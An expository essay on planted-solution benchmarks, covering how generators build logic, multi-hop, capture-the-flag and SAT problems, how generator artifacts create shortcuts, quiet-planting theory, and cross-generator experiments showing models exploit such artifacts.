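# What planted-solution evaluation tasks measure about model reasoning

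## How a test problem is built from its solution

A planted-solution task is a test problem written to fit a solution that its author has already chosen. The writer of a logic puzzle lays out a proof before writing the puzzle, and the writer of a hacking exercise chooses the security hole before anyone has to look for it. Often a generator, which is a program or fixed procedure, produces the problems together with their answers. Researchers give such problems to language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, and use the scores as a measure of reasoning. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks (standard sets of test problems for language models) and found that 40.7% used constructed tasks, a wider category that would include most planted problems.

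Building a problem from its solution guarantees that it has one, and a script can mark the response because the answer is already known. Lample and Charton (2019), in *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics*, point out that the integral of a function as simple as exp(x²) can't be expressed in the usual functions, so integration exercises drawn at random would include some impossible ones. New problems also take very little effort to generate, and their difficulty is adjustable. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) offers more than 100 generators, along with answer-checking programs and difficulty settings such as the number of nodes in a graph or the degree of a polynomial. Building a problem this way doesn't constrain how a solver reaches the answer.

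### A logic problem from a proof

Take the goal "Charlie is quiet". The generator picks a rule that could yield it: if someone is big and young, then they are quiet. Charlie must now be big and young. The generator leaves "Charlie is big" as a bare fact and grows the other branch further, using the rules that kind people are young and that blue people are kind, until it arrives at "Charlie is blue". There the proof tree stops. Its leaves are two facts and three rules, and the generator states these as premises in shuffled order. Then it mixes in distractors, statements that play no part in the proof: Erin is young, Dave is white, anyone young and not kind is big. The question is whether Charlie is quiet, and the answer is yes. (The sentences come from an example in *ProofWriter* by Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2020), who produced their problems by a different procedure.)

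The planted depth of this problem, meaning the number of steps in the solution the generator started from, is three. Juran, Kachler and Sileo (2026), in *Certify What You Plant*, describe the same recipe as the usual way to set difficulty: sample a proof of the wanted depth, state its leaves, add distractors, and report the depth. But the problem may have other proofs. If the distractors include "Charlie is young", a single rule application is enough, and the steps through blue and kind are optional. Juran and colleagues call a step mandatory if it occurs in every possible proof under a stated set of inference rules, and they call the number of mandatory steps the certified depth. If the rules only allow applying one rule at a time to known facts, the added sentence lowers the certified depth from three to one, while the planted depth remains three. The problem then falls below the difficulty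 floor, the minimum difficulty that a generator setting is supposed to guarantee.

A test also needs questions with the answer "no". A generator could make these by negating provable statements, but then the word "not" would give the answer away. This would be a generator artifact, a statistical trace of how the problems were made that reveals something about the answer. Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020), in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, took care to avoid this one. Their rules count any unprovable statement as false, so they could also take unprovable statements, negate half of them, and label those true, which puts "not" in both true and false statements.

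### A two-hop question from two facts

A multi-hop question is meant to be answerable only by combining two or more separate facts. *MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) builds such questions from existing single-fact questions. Two of these are "Who was the first President of Namibia?", with the answer Sam Nujoma, and "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?", with the answer Hifikepunye Pohamba. Replacing Nujoma's name in the second question with the description from the first gives "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" A program accepts a pair only if the final answer does not appear in the first question and the two facts come from different paragraphs. The solver then receives both paragraphs, along with others as distractors.

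Those other paragraphs determine whether a reader needs both hops. If the text mentions only one person who succeeded anybody, a reader can ignore Namibia. This is called a shortcut, a way to reach the right answer without the reasoning the task was meant to require. Trivedi and colleagues show a real case from HotpotQA, an older collection of crowd-written questions. The question concerns the famous satirical novel by the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect*, but the accompanying text mentions only one person best known for a satirical novel, so a reader doesn't need to work out who the author is.

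This matters more as questions get longer. Suppose a model gets each hop right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and can get the last hop right without the earlier ones with probability *r*. Working through all *k* hops succeeds with probability at most *p*^*k*, while the shortcut of guessing from the last hop alone succeeds with probability up to *r*, however large *k* is. With *p* = 0.9 and *r* = 0.7, working through four hops succeeds about 66% of the time, so the shortcut is more likely to succeed, and a fifth hop would not make the question harder for a model that takes it. Trivedi and colleagues therefore aim for questions in which *r* is smaller than *p*^*k*.

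### A hacking challenge from a flaw and a flag

A capture-the-flag challenge, or CTF, is a planted task from security. *Capture the Flags* (Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a program or system with a deliberately introduced vulnerability, which the player exploits to recover a secret value, the flag. The flaw in Dynastic, a very simple example from the paper, is a cipher with no secret key. It moves each letter forward through the alphabet by the letter's position in the message, counting from zero. To build a miniature version, a designer chooses that flaw first and then a flag, such as OPEN. O stays where it is, P moves one place to Q, E moves two to G, and N moves three to Q. The player receives the text OQGQ and the encryption code, notices that the code contains no secret, and reverses the shifts. The grader then compares the player's answer with the flag.

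Dynastic belongs to *Cybench* (2024), a benchmark of 40 tasks from four hacking competitions. CTF challenges range from toy puzzles to close simulations of professional work. People write most of them by hand, but programs can generate variants. Some challenges check for a fixed flag, while others, as *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) explains, create a new flag each time they run. A tool from Honarvar and colleagues changes the code instead of the flag. It renames variables, inserts loops that never execute and scrambles the source, which turns one challenge into 24 versions (including the original) that the same attack solves.

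Players in a capture-the-flag (CTF) security contest can take shortcuts too. A player who finds the flag OPEN in a leftover file, or remembers it from a published walkthrough, submits the same answer as one who broke the cipher.

### Forward and backward generation

Each of these examples uses backward generation, which means choosing a solution and then writing a problem that fits it. Forward generation means writing a problem first and then solving it. Lample and Charton needed millions of integration exercises to train a model, and they tried both methods. For forward generation, they drew random functions, had a computer algebra system integrate them, and threw away any it could not integrate. For backward generation, they differentiated random functions and kept each derivative as the problem and the original function as the answer. Differentiation always works and takes almost no time,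 so the backward collection was not limited to problems that existing software could solve.

The two directions produce different problems. Forward exercises averaged 19 symbols and their answers 50, while backward exercises averaged 70 and their answers 21. A textbook item like x³ sin x almost never turns up backward, because its integral has 15 operators and is unlikely to be drawn at random. A problem counted as solved if any of 50 candidate answers was right. By that measure, a model trained on forward exercises solved 96.2% of new forward exercises and 17.2% of backward ones. A model trained on backward exercises solved 99.7% of new backward exercises and 27.5% of forward ones. These were small networks built for one job in 2019, so the results are weak evidence about current general models. They do show that a model can score near-perfectly on one generator's problems and still fail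 most problems of the same nominal kind.

Papers use these terms differently. Juran and colleagues use "forward generation" to mean sampling a proof and putting it into words, but this is backward generation in Lample and Charton's sense because it starts from the solution.

Integration also illustrates an unplanted task, which has a checkable goal but no solution path that its authors put there or know of. The tester gives the solver a random function that nobody has integrated, then differentiates the answer to check it. This check is as strict as for a planted problem, but failure is ambiguous because there may be no solution to find. In security, the equivalent task is to search ordinary software for a flaw that nobody inserted on purpose.

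### From bAbI to generator suites

Generated reasoning tests predate today's models, and their early scores are out of date. Weston, Bordes and colleagues (2015) introduced bAbI in *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering*. Its twenty small tasks come from a simulated world where characters walk between rooms and pick things up. The program reads the answers off the state of the simulation, so this is forward generation. In the same year, according to *NIZKCTF* (2017), Carnegie Mellon University released an automatic problem generator for hacking competitions that gave players different instances of one challenge, so that organisers could catch copied flags. The kinship test CLUTRR, by Sinha, Sodhani and colleagues (2019), is planted in the full sense. Its generator draws a random family tree, picks a relation to ask about, works back from that relation to a chain of facts that implies it,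 and turns the facts into a story using 6,016 paraphrases by crowd workers. RuleTaker, the dataset of Clark and colleagues, uses forward generation. Its generator draws random facts and rules, derives every conclusion that follows from them, and then picks a question at the wanted depth. A model trained on it reached 99% accuracy, but Clark and colleagues expressly left open whether it was "reasoning". ProofWriter later supplied the complete set of proofs for each provable answer, which came to more than 3,000 proofs for some questions at depth five.

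These older tests are still in use. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) tests a learned component that receives CLUTRR's family graphs instead of the text. The component gets every story with five to ten relations right and misses only nine shorter ones, in which the benchmark's own rules lead to two different relations. Planting guarantees that the stored answer is correct, but not that it is the only correct answer. The larger change since 2020 is in scale and purpose. Reasoning Gym covers algebra, graphs, logic, games and more in one library, which Stojanovski and colleagues built mainly to train models and also to test them.

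### What a score can support

If a model answers 90% of a set of planted problems correctly, the score alone establishes only that it got those answers. People also tend to infer that the model used the intended reasoning, or that it would manage a natural task of similar difficulty.

A model can reach the right answer without the intended reasoning, and hacking tests help reveal this because they log every command. In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) examined 1,435 attempts by six recent models at 240 challenges. Depending on the benchmark, they could trace between 62% and 87% of the recovered flags to an attack the model had carried out. The logs show no such attack for the rest. This does not prove that the model took a shortcut, but an ordinary scoreboard gives all of these flags the same credit.

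A claim that a model will succeed on natural tasks also needs its own evidence. A model might apply Charlie's rules exactly as intended and still fail to reason correctly about a contract or a court judgment, where nobody has sorted the premises into short sentences. Weston and colleagues argued in 2015 that a system that passes all their tasks is not necessarily close to full reasoning, but that a system failing any of them will probably fail real tasks that need the same kind of reasoning. The first claim seems right, but the second holds only if the reasoning caused the failure rather than, for example, the stilted English of the templates.

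Construct validity is psychologists' term for the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Bean and colleagues break the question into the phenomenon of interest, the task that stands in for it, the metric that scores the task, and the claim people make from the score. For the Charlie problem these would be deduction, a page of facts and rules, the share of correct yes-or-no answers (random guessing gets about half right), and perhaps "this model can reason deductively". Each step from one to the next can fail separately. Only 53.4% of the benchmarks they reviewed came with any evidence of construct validity.

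Contamination, where a model has already had access to the test material, weakens the links further. In instance-level contamination, the test problem or its answer was available to the model during training or during the test, as with the player who remembers OPEN. In generator-level contamination, the model trained on other problems from the same generator or a close relative of it. For example, it may have trained on a hundred thousand problems about colourful, kind and quiet people without seeing the one about Charlie. Stojanovski and colleagues argue that their library removes concerns about memorisation because no two instances are identical. Fresh instances do guard against a model recalling a particular answer, but they don't prevent generator-level contamination if a developer has already used the generator for training. Whatever the model learned from patterns in the generator's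 problems, whether a real skill or a shortcut, it can use again on new ones.

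## What theory says about hiding a solution in a problem

Computer scientists were planting solutions long before language models existed, because anyone who writes a puzzle-solving program needs test problems with known answers. Much of their theory concerns satisfiability, or SAT. A SAT problem is a list of clauses about variables that are each either true or false. A clause joins a few literals with "or", and a literal is a variable or its negation. The clause "A or not B or C" excludes only the combination in which A is false, B is true and C is false. The solver has to find an assignment, meaning a value for every variable, that makes at least one literal true in every clause. 3-SAT, the version with three literals per clause, is simple enough that one can calculate how much a generator's problems reveal about their planted solutions.

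### The trace of a hidden assignment

A generator of planted 3-SAT problems first picks a hidden assignment at random. For each clause, it then draws three variables and decides which of them to negate. The three variables can form eight different clauses, depending on which are negated, and the hidden assignment satisfies seven of them. The obvious procedure is to choose among those seven with equal probability.

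If the hidden assignment makes A, B and C all true, the generator can negate any of them in a clause, but not all three. Variable A appears without "not" in four of the seven permitted clauses and with "not" in three. The same count holds for any other hidden values, so each literal agrees with the hidden assignment with probability 4/7, or about 57%. A solver can use this without reasoning about clauses, by counting each variable's plain and negated occurrences and choosing the value that matches the majority.

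For a variable with 40 occurrences, an average of 22.9 agree with the hidden value, with a standard deviation of 3.1. The majority is right 77.5% of the time, wrong 14.2% of the time, and tied 8.3% of the time. Breaking ties with a coin toss raises the success rate to about 82%. The success rate is 70% with 13 occurrences and 99.8% with 400.

*Quiet Planting for k-SAT, Multiple Solutions of Arbitrary Geometry* (Ahmadi, Banihashem and colleagues, 2026) describes formulas planted this way as solvable in linear time by majority vote. This method needs a formula with many clauses. When each variable occurs 40 times, the vote still gets nearly one variable in five wrong, although it gives a search program a good starting point.

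Trained solvers can learn the same trick. *Concept Learning in the Wild* (2024) examined NeuroSAT, a neural network that learned to solve SAT problems from examples. After its first round of computation, the network's assignment matched the majority vote on planted formulas and on two other collections. NeuroSAT then revises this assignment, but on a planted formula its starting point already leans towards the answer.

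The clue also appears in some formulas without a planted assignment. *On the random satisfiable process* (2008) analyses formulas built by going through clauses in random order and keeping each one that leaves the formula satisfiable. When there are enough clauses, the vote on a variable can be wrong only if the clause counts differ greatly from their expected values.

### Quiet planting

In some problems the obvious procedure leaves no such trace. *Hiding Quiet Solutions in Random Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Krzakala and Zdeborová, 2009) calls this quiet planting. Its main example is graph colouring, where the solver must colour points so that no line joins two points of the same colour. The generator colours the points at random, then draws lines only between points of different colours. The procedure treats all colours alike, so the solver can't infer a point's colour from its number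 of lines.

Up to a certain number of lines per point, the planted graphs have the same statistical properties as random graphs. A standard search program's results on the two kinds did not visibly differ in a test with five colours and 100,000 points. With more lines, random graphs stop having valid colourings, and planted graphs have only the planted solution and colourings close to it. None of the methods Krzakala and Zdeborová tried could find these in reasonable time. The problem becomes easy again once the average number of lines per point exceeds (*q* − 1)² for *q* colours, which is 16 for five colours. With three colours, the planted problem is easy throughout.

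These results did not cover SAT, where the obvious procedure leaves a trace. *Reweighted belief propagation and quiet planting for random K-SAT* (Krzakala, Mézard and Zdeborová, 2012) extended the idea to SAT by changing how often the generator uses clauses with one, two or three literals that are true under the hidden assignment. Half of all literals must be true on average, which makes the majority vote no better than chance. In 3-SAT, one set of weights that achieves this uses clauses with one true literal 57% of the time, two 35% and three 7%.

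But this only moves the bias to pairs of literals. Two literals in the same clause now have opposite truth values 62% of the time, rather than the 50% expected by chance, and a solver can exploit that by comparing pairs. Krzakala and colleagues found that this version of 3-SAT is easy for two standard methods, however many clauses it has. Longer clauses hide the solution better. With four literals per clause, problems are hard between 9.93 and 10.91 clauses per variable, and with five, they are hard between 21.12 and 35.40. These figures come from statistical physics methods that lack a full proof, and Krzakala and colleagues make no claim about arbitrary algorithms.

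### Distribution complexity and its loophole

Feldman, Perkins and Vempala (2013), in *On the Complexity of Random Satisfiability Problems with Planted Solutions*, measure how well a generator hides its solution. Each true literal in a clause has the value −1, and each false one has the value +1. If these values were independent coin flips, the product of the values at any set of positions in the clause would average zero. The distribution complexity *r* is the size of the smallest set of positions for which the average is not zero. In the obvious planting of 3-SAT, the value at a single position averages 3/7 − 4/7 = −1/7, so *r* is 1. The balanced weights raise it to 2. A generator that uses only clauses with an odd number of true literals raises it to 3.

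| How the generator picks 3-SAT clauses | One true literal | Two | Three | A given literal is true | Two given literals match | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven patterns equally | 43% | 43% | 14% | 57% | 43% | 1 |
| Balanced weights | 57% | 35% | 7% | 50% | 38% | 2 |
| Odd numbers only | 75% | 0% | 25% | 50% | 50% | 3 |

The value of *r* largely determines how many clauses a solver needs. For *n* variables, roughly *n*^(*r*/2) clauses are enough to find the hidden assignment when *r* is at least 2. Feldman and colleagues proved that statistical algorithms, which learn about a formula only by estimating averages over its clauses, can't succeed with substantially fewer. Most standard optimisation methods have a statistical version. The bound also applies to the easier task of telling a planted formula from a random one. With 10,000 variables and *r* = 3, statistical algorithms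 need on the order of a million clauses, but random 3-SAT formulas with 10,000 variables stop having solutions at about 43,000. Over a wide range between these two counts, a solution exists only because the generator put it there, and statistical algorithms can't find it.

The rule in the last row of the table requires an odd number of true literals, meaning one or three, which leaves four patterns: true-false-false, false-true-false, false-false-true and true-true-true. Each position is true in two of the four, and any two positions show each of their four combinations exactly once, so counting single literals or pairs reveals nothing. But the rule has a loophole, because it turns every clause into an equation. With 1 for true and 0 for false, if "A or B or not C" has an odd number of true literals, then A + B + (1 − C) is odd, so A + B + C is even.

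Suppose four clauses give these equations:

- A + B + C is even
- A + B + D is even
- A + C + D is odd
- B + C + D is even

Adding the first two equations cancels A and B and leaves C + D even, so C and D are equal. The third equation then makes A true, and the fourth makes B false. Substituting those values into the first equation makes C true, so D is true too. Gaussian elimination does this systematically, and a computer completes it quickly even with thousands of variables. It works with exact equations instead of averages, so the lower bound for statistical algorithms doesn't apply to it.

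In 3-SAT this conflict is unavoidable. Feldman and colleagues point out that only parity clauses, possibly with noise, reach the maximum *r*, and that they guarantee a solution only without noise, which is exactly when Gaussian elimination works. A generator can defeat elimination by mixing in some completely random clauses, but the hidden assignment will violate about one in eight of those. Longer clauses permit a compromise. In 4-SAT, using clauses with one, two, three and four true literals in the proportions 3 : 3 : 1 : 1 gives *r* = 3 and a guaranteed solution without reducing every clause to an equation. It is still uncertain exactly which problems elimination can solve. Feldman and colleagues conjectured an answer in an earlier version of their paper, but Applebaum and Lovett disproved it by combining elimination with fixing the values of some variables.

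In a June 2026 paper, Ahmadi and colleagues hide many solutions in one formula. The older recipe chooses the negations by the same rule whichever variables are in the clause. They proved that this can't produce a second solution that differs from the first in exactly *k* variables, where *k* is the clause length, because some permitted clause would always exclude it. Their generator lets the negations depend on the variables, and it uses an error-correcting code to decide which groups of literals must have a fixed parity. A code with 2^*t* words of *k* bits each, any two differing in at least *r* places, can hide up to 2^*t* − 1 solutions at complexity *r*, and the problem's designer chooses how far apart they lie. The Hamming code with 7-bit words, for example, has *t* = 4 and *r* = 3, so it could hide 15 solutions at complexity 3. A single solution in clauses of the same length can reach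 complexity 7.

Gaussian elimination still solves these formulas unless the generator adds a little noise. A separate theorem in the paper, about formulas with very many solutions, assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is roughly the claim that solving 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. In October 2026 OpenAI said its models had disproved that hypothesis, and independent researchers were examining the claim, according to Science Official's *OpenAI Claims AI Disproved 30-Year-Old Computer Science Assumption* (2026). If the disproof holds, the theorem loses its premise, but the bounds for statistical algorithms don't depend on the hypothesis.

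A generator can also avoid the problem by using a different kind of puzzle. *Hiding solutions in model RB* (Zhou, 2021) studies a family in which each variable has many possible values and each constraint lists the permitted combinations. A constraint on two variables with 50 values each has 2,500 possible pairs. If it permits three quarters of them, planting a solution forces one of the 1,875 permitted pairs and leaves the rest random. The hidden value of a variable then appears in about 37.7 permitted pairs on average, and any other value in about 37.5. Zhou proved that, in the range where random problems of this family have solutions, an algorithm's success rate on problems with one or two hidden solutions approaches its rate on problems without them as the problems grow larger.

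### Why fast labelling makes an easier task

In the problems above, the solver knows that a solution exists and has to find it. Many reasoning tests instead use yes-or-no questions, such as whether Charlie is quiet, and their generators must produce correctly labeled problems of both kinds, those where the answer is yes and those where it is no. Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster (2020) proved a general limit on such generators in *It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach*.

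The theorem uses three standard classes of problem. A yes-or-no problem is in NP if every "yes" has a short certificate that a program can check quickly. It is in coNP if every "no" has one. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP. SAT is NP-hard and in NP, since a satisfying assignment is a certificate for "yes". Nobody knows of a kind of certificate for "no" that is always short, and most complexity theorists believe none exists, which is equivalent to NP ≠ coNP.

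Suppose a fast generator uses a sequence of random bits to produce a formula with the label "unsatisfiable". Anyone who has those bits can quickly confirm the label by rerunning the generator and getting the same output, so the bits are a short certificate for "no". Every "yes" from this generator has a certificate for the same reason. The task of classifying the generator's problems is therefore in both NP and coNP. The solver never sees the bits, but membership in these classes only requires that certificates exist. If the task were NP-hard, every problem in NP would have short certificates for "no", and NP would equal coNP. Assuming NP ≠ coNP, the task is not NP-hard, even though the original problem is, and no fast generator of labelled problems can produce every instance of an NP-hard problem.

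The argument applies to forward generation as well as planting, as long as the whole procedure, including the solving, is fast. The only ways to avoid it are to label the problems with a slow, exact solver or to leave them unlabelled.

How much easier the task becomes depends on the generator. Yehuda and colleagues constructed an extreme case. They defined a new problem from an NP-hard set of strings, chosen so that no fast process can produce a member of the set except with vanishing probability. A string that starts with 1 counts as "yes" if the rest is outside the set, and a string that starts with 0 counts as "yes" if the rest is inside. The new problem is also NP-hard, but in practically every string a fast generator produces, the rest is outside the set, so the first bit alone gives the answer. They invented this problem for the proof, and they only conjecture that milder versions of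 the effect are common.

Their experiment used the practical problem of deciding whether one database query's results always contain another's. They labelled a small set of query pairs with a theorem prover, then generated 99 more from each pair by rewriting it in ways that preserve the label. Five small neural networks trained on the resulting pairs averaged 94.2% accuracy on 500,000 new problems from the same procedure. Accuracy was lower on the full set of 537 million pairs of a certain small size, even though always answering "no" would have scored above 90% there. It was lower still on a balanced set of 250,000 pairs of large queries that the prover had labelled.

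Yehuda and colleagues concluded that the networks had learned to exploit a property of the generation method. They did not identify the property, and the large queries differed from most of the training problems in both size and origin. Still, the experiment shows that the 94.2% result did not carry over to the wider problem. The theorem alone wouldn't have predicted the drop, because it doesn't limit how well a network trained on the easier task might do on other problems.

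Fast labelled generators can still be useful. *Target-Aware Data Augmentation for SAT Prediction* (2026) builds SAT problems whose labels are guaranteed without running a solver, and shapes them to resemble the target benchmark. Networks trained on these problems improved, and generation was orders of magnitude faster.

### Hard problems with known answers need one-way functions

Ideally, a test author would have a generator that quickly produces hard problems together with their solutions. Impagliazzo (1995) explained in *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* that this requires a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse on typical inputs. The usual candidate is multiplying two large primes. Multiplying 89 by 97 to get 8,633 is easy, but finding the factors of 8,633 takes more work. Much of today's encryption relies on the difficulty of factoring products of primes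 hundreds of digits long. Picking two primes and asking for the factors of their product is therefore a planted-solution task.

Every generator of hard solved problems contains a one-way function, which takes the generator's random bits as input and outputs the problem. If one-way functions didn't exist, any fast computation could be reversed on nearly all inputs, so a solver could work back from the problem to random bits that produce it. These might not be the original bits, but running the generator on them would give the same problem along with a valid solution, so the problems wouldn't be hard. Conversely, any one-way function *f* can be used to generate hard solved problems. The generator chooses *x* and publishes *f*(*x*), and the solver has to find any input with that output.

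Impagliazzo used the name Pessiland for a possible world with hard problems but no one-way functions. A teacher there trying to embarrass the young Gauss can easily set questions that Gauss can't answer, but the teacher can't answer them either. Difficult tests there could not have planted solutions. Nobody has ruled out Pessiland. In *On the Construction of One-Way Functions from Average Case Hardness*, Livne (2009) studied whether one could convert a source of hard unsolved problems into a source of hard problems with known solutions. According to the survey *Average-Case Complexity*, it is a long-standing open question whether one-way functions would follow even from P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems with quickly checkable solutions can't be solved quickly.

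This also explains why the guarantees for quiet planting cover only certain algorithms. A proof that some planted SAT generator defeats every fast algorithm would show that one-way functions exist, which would imply P ≠ NP. P ≠ NP was still unproved in late November 2026, when *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reported on what a solution could mean for encryption. A few days earlier, Anthropic and then OpenAI had proved its algebraic counterpart, VP ≠ VNP. Researchers have regarded that problem as a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s, according to *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026). Yehuda and colleagues rely on NP ≠ coNP, which is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, so it is also unproved.

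### How much of this applies to reasoning tests

These theorems mostly describe what happens as problems grow without limit, but a benchmark contains a finite number of modestly sized problems. A formula with 20 variables, for example, has 1,048,576 possible assignments, and a laptop can try them all in seconds, however well the generator hid the solution.

An NP-complete problem type does not guarantee difficult questions either. *Nondeterministic Polynomial-time Problem Challenge* (2025) tests language models on generated NP-complete problems and makes them harder through settings such as the number of variables. But NP-completeness concerns the worst cases of a problem type, which a generator may rarely produce. For example, 3-SAT with a solution planted in the obvious way belongs to an NP-complete type, but adding clauses eventually makes it easier because they give the majority vote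 more evidence.

A particular model can also fail at a problem that is easy in theory. Solving 200 parity equations by elimination takes thousands of small steps, and a language model working in text could make a mistake at any step. The same model with a programming tool could solve them quickly with a short script. In complexity theory the problem is the same with or without the tool, but the two versions test different things about the model. For the same reason, the existence of a shortcut such as the majority vote doesn't show that a model uses it.

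The theorem of Yehuda and colleagues limits only NP-hard problems, so it doesn't apply to the problem about Charlie. The rules there only add new facts to known ones, and a program can quickly apply them until nothing new appears. Two-hop questions and hacking challenges have no agreed formal definition that would place them in a complexity class. The planted 3-SAT calculation is relevant to more tasks. A generator that selects parts of a problem because they fit the answer may change how often those parts appear, and a solver can use the change. In 3-SAT, the shift from 1/2 to 4/7 can be calculated, but for a generator that writes sentences about kind, blue and quiet people, it has to be measured.

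## Experiments that change the generator and keep the problem

One way to measure such a trace is to train a model on one generator's problems and test it on another's, keeping the puzzle's rules the same. A model that has learned the rules should do about equally well on both, provided the new problems are no harder. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) ran this experiment in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, using puzzles much like the one about Charlie.

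### One set of puzzles, two generators

SimpleLogic puzzles consist of facts ("Alice is tender"), rules ("If tender and plain, then elegant") and a question ("Alice is elegant?"). The answer is true if the facts and rules prove it, and false otherwise. Each puzzle uses 5 to 30 adjectives from a list of 150, at most four rules per adjective, and one to three conditions per rule. The required reasoning depth ranges from zero to six steps. Every sentence follows a template and the adjectives' meanings don't affect the answer, so a model needs no outside knowledge.

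The model was BERT, a 12-layer language model that Google released in 2018. Zhang and colleagues first checked that it was big enough to solve the puzzles. They set its weights by hand so that the first layer parses the text and each later layer applies every rule whose conditions already hold. With these weights, BERT solved every puzzle of up to ten steps, so it can represent the right algorithm, although that doesn't mean training will produce it.

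They then wrote two generators. The rule-priority generator draws random facts and rules, then computes what follows from them. The label-priority generator first sets which adjectives are true of Alice and sorts all the adjectives into layers. It then plants a proof by giving each true adjective above the bottom layer a rule whose conditions are true adjectives from the layer below. It also adds random rules, leaving out any that would make a false adjective true. Both generators can produce any puzzle in SimpleLogic, so they differ only in how often they produce each one.

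Zhang and colleagues generated 560,000 puzzles with each method, trained one BERT model on each set, and tested both models on puzzles from both methods. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at each depth.

| Trained on | Tested on | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-priority | Rule-priority | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 95.5 |
| Rule-priority | Label-priority | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 90.4 | 75.0 | 57.3 |
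| Label-priority | Label-priority | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Label-priority | Rule-priority | 97.3 | 66.9 | 53.0 | 54.2 | 59.5 | 65.6 | 69.2 |
| Both | Both | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.4 | 98.8 | 98.1 | 95.6 |
| Both | LP* | 98.1 | 97.2 | 92.5 | 80.3 | 65.8 | 55.6 | 55.2 |

Each model was nearly perfect on its own generator's puzzles. On the other generator's puzzles, the rule-priority model fell to 57.3% at depth 6 and the label-priority model to 53.0% at depth 2, where chance is 50%. The rule-priority model's accuracy held up until depth 3 and then declined, as it might if the model had learned a few steps of the real procedure. The label-priority model improved again as the puzzles got deeper. If it were limited only by how many steps it could carry out, it would not do better on longer proofs, so it was probably relying on something else.

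Training on both collections didn't solve the problem. At depth 6, the model trained on the mixture scored 95.6% on puzzles like those in its training data but 55.2% on puzzles from LP*, a slightly changed label-priority generator that tends to give each conclusion more alternative proofs. Zhang and colleagues conclude that BERT had not learned to reason. The evidence for that conclusion is stronger on deep puzzles than on shallow ones, since the same model still got 92.5% of the two-step LP* puzzles right.

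### Why the number of rules predicts the answer

In this kind of logic, an extra rule can never undo a proof, so with the same adjectives and facts, a puzzle with more rules tends to have more provable conclusions. The answer is "true" for 49.9% of rule-priority puzzles with 38 rules and 92.7% of those with 80, so a model could guess from the number of rules alone. Unlike the majority vote in planted 3-SAT, this clue doesn't depend on planting. Zhang and colleagues found it in both collections and in puzzles drawn uniformly from the whole space. But the relation between rule count and answer differs between generators, so a guess tuned to one goes wrong on another.

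A designer can remove the clue by discarding "true" puzzles until half of those at each rule count are false, but of 2,322 puzzles with 80 rules, only 339 would remain. To keep the same spread of rule counts, Zhang and colleagues generated ten times as many puzzles as they needed and balanced them up to 80 rules. Generating the puzzles took 20 hours on a 40-core computer. Going up to 110 rules would have taken more than 100 times as many puzzles as they needed.

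At depth 6, the model trained on the original rule-priority puzzles scored 95.5% on those puzzles and 88.3% on the balanced ones. Zhang and colleagues say that only its use of the rule count can explain this drop. That seems a little too strong, because a model trained on the balanced puzzles also did worse on them (94.4%) than on the original ones (97.0%). The balanced puzzles may be somewhat harder, which could account for about a third of the drop. On label-priority puzzles at depth 6, the model trained on balanced puzzles scored 68.1%, compared with 57.3% for the model trained on the original ones. The rule count clearly mattered, but removing it closed only about a quarter of the gap to the 99.0% scored by the model trained on label-priority puzzles.

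Other clues remained, because more facts also make a conclusion easier to prove and rules with more conditions apply less often. These clues are stronger in combination. Of the rule-priority puzzles with 15 facts, 90.8% have the answer "true". The share rises to 97.5% if the rules and facts also have a certain average length, and to 99.1% if there are also exactly 58 rules. To balance that last group, a generator would have to produce about 56 puzzles for every one it kept, because it could keep only the 0.9% that are false and an equal number of true ones. Zhang and colleagues argue that there are too many such features to remove them all, and that some are too complex for anyone to name.

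Balancing the answers within each puzzle is an easier way to control for some features. *RobustLR* (2022), a test of deductive reasoning, adapts the label-priority method so that each set of facts and rules comes with similar numbers of statements for each possible answer. All the statements about one set share its rule count, so a model can't use the count to tell their answers apart. It could still infer the answer from properties of a single statement, such as how many rules lead to it.

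### Integrals and Lyapunov functions

Lample and Charton's integration models are an earlier case of the same failure. Each solved fewer than 28% of the other generator's exercises. Backward exercises tend to be longer than their answers, so a model trained on them learns to produce integrals shorter than the input. It then fails on simple functions like x⁵ sin x, whose integrals are longer.

Lample and Charton also built a third generator, which uses integration by parts to derive new integrals from known ones. For example, it uses the integral of cos x, which is sin x, to find that the integral of x sin x is sin x − x cos x. Much like the forward generator, it produces short exercises with longer answers. Adding these exercises to the backward training set raised accuracy on forward exercises from 27.5% to 56.1%, and adding forward exercises as well raised it to 94.3%.

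The forward-trained model's drop on backward exercises is harder to interpret, because some of it may reflect more difficult exercises. SymPy, the algebra program that produced the model's training answers, solved only 30% of the backward exercises. Changing the generator usually changes the difficulty too, and a cross-test alone can't separate the two effects.

In *Global Lyapunov functions*, Alfarano, Charton and Hayat (2024) used backward generation for a problem with no general method of solution. A Lyapunov function is a quantity, something like energy, that never increases as a system moves, and finding one proves that the system is stable. Their generator picks the function first, then builds a system to match. They give two warnings about this approach.

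The first is that a model may be able to read the solution off the problem. A generator that starts from the roots 3, 5 and 7 can produce the polynomial 2(X² + 1)(X − 3)(X − 5)(X − 7), whose factors show those roots. Multiplying it out gives 2X⁵ − 30X⁴ + 144X³ − 240X² + 142X − 210, which hides them. A solver can still use ordinary algebra to narrow the search, since any whole-number root must divide 210.

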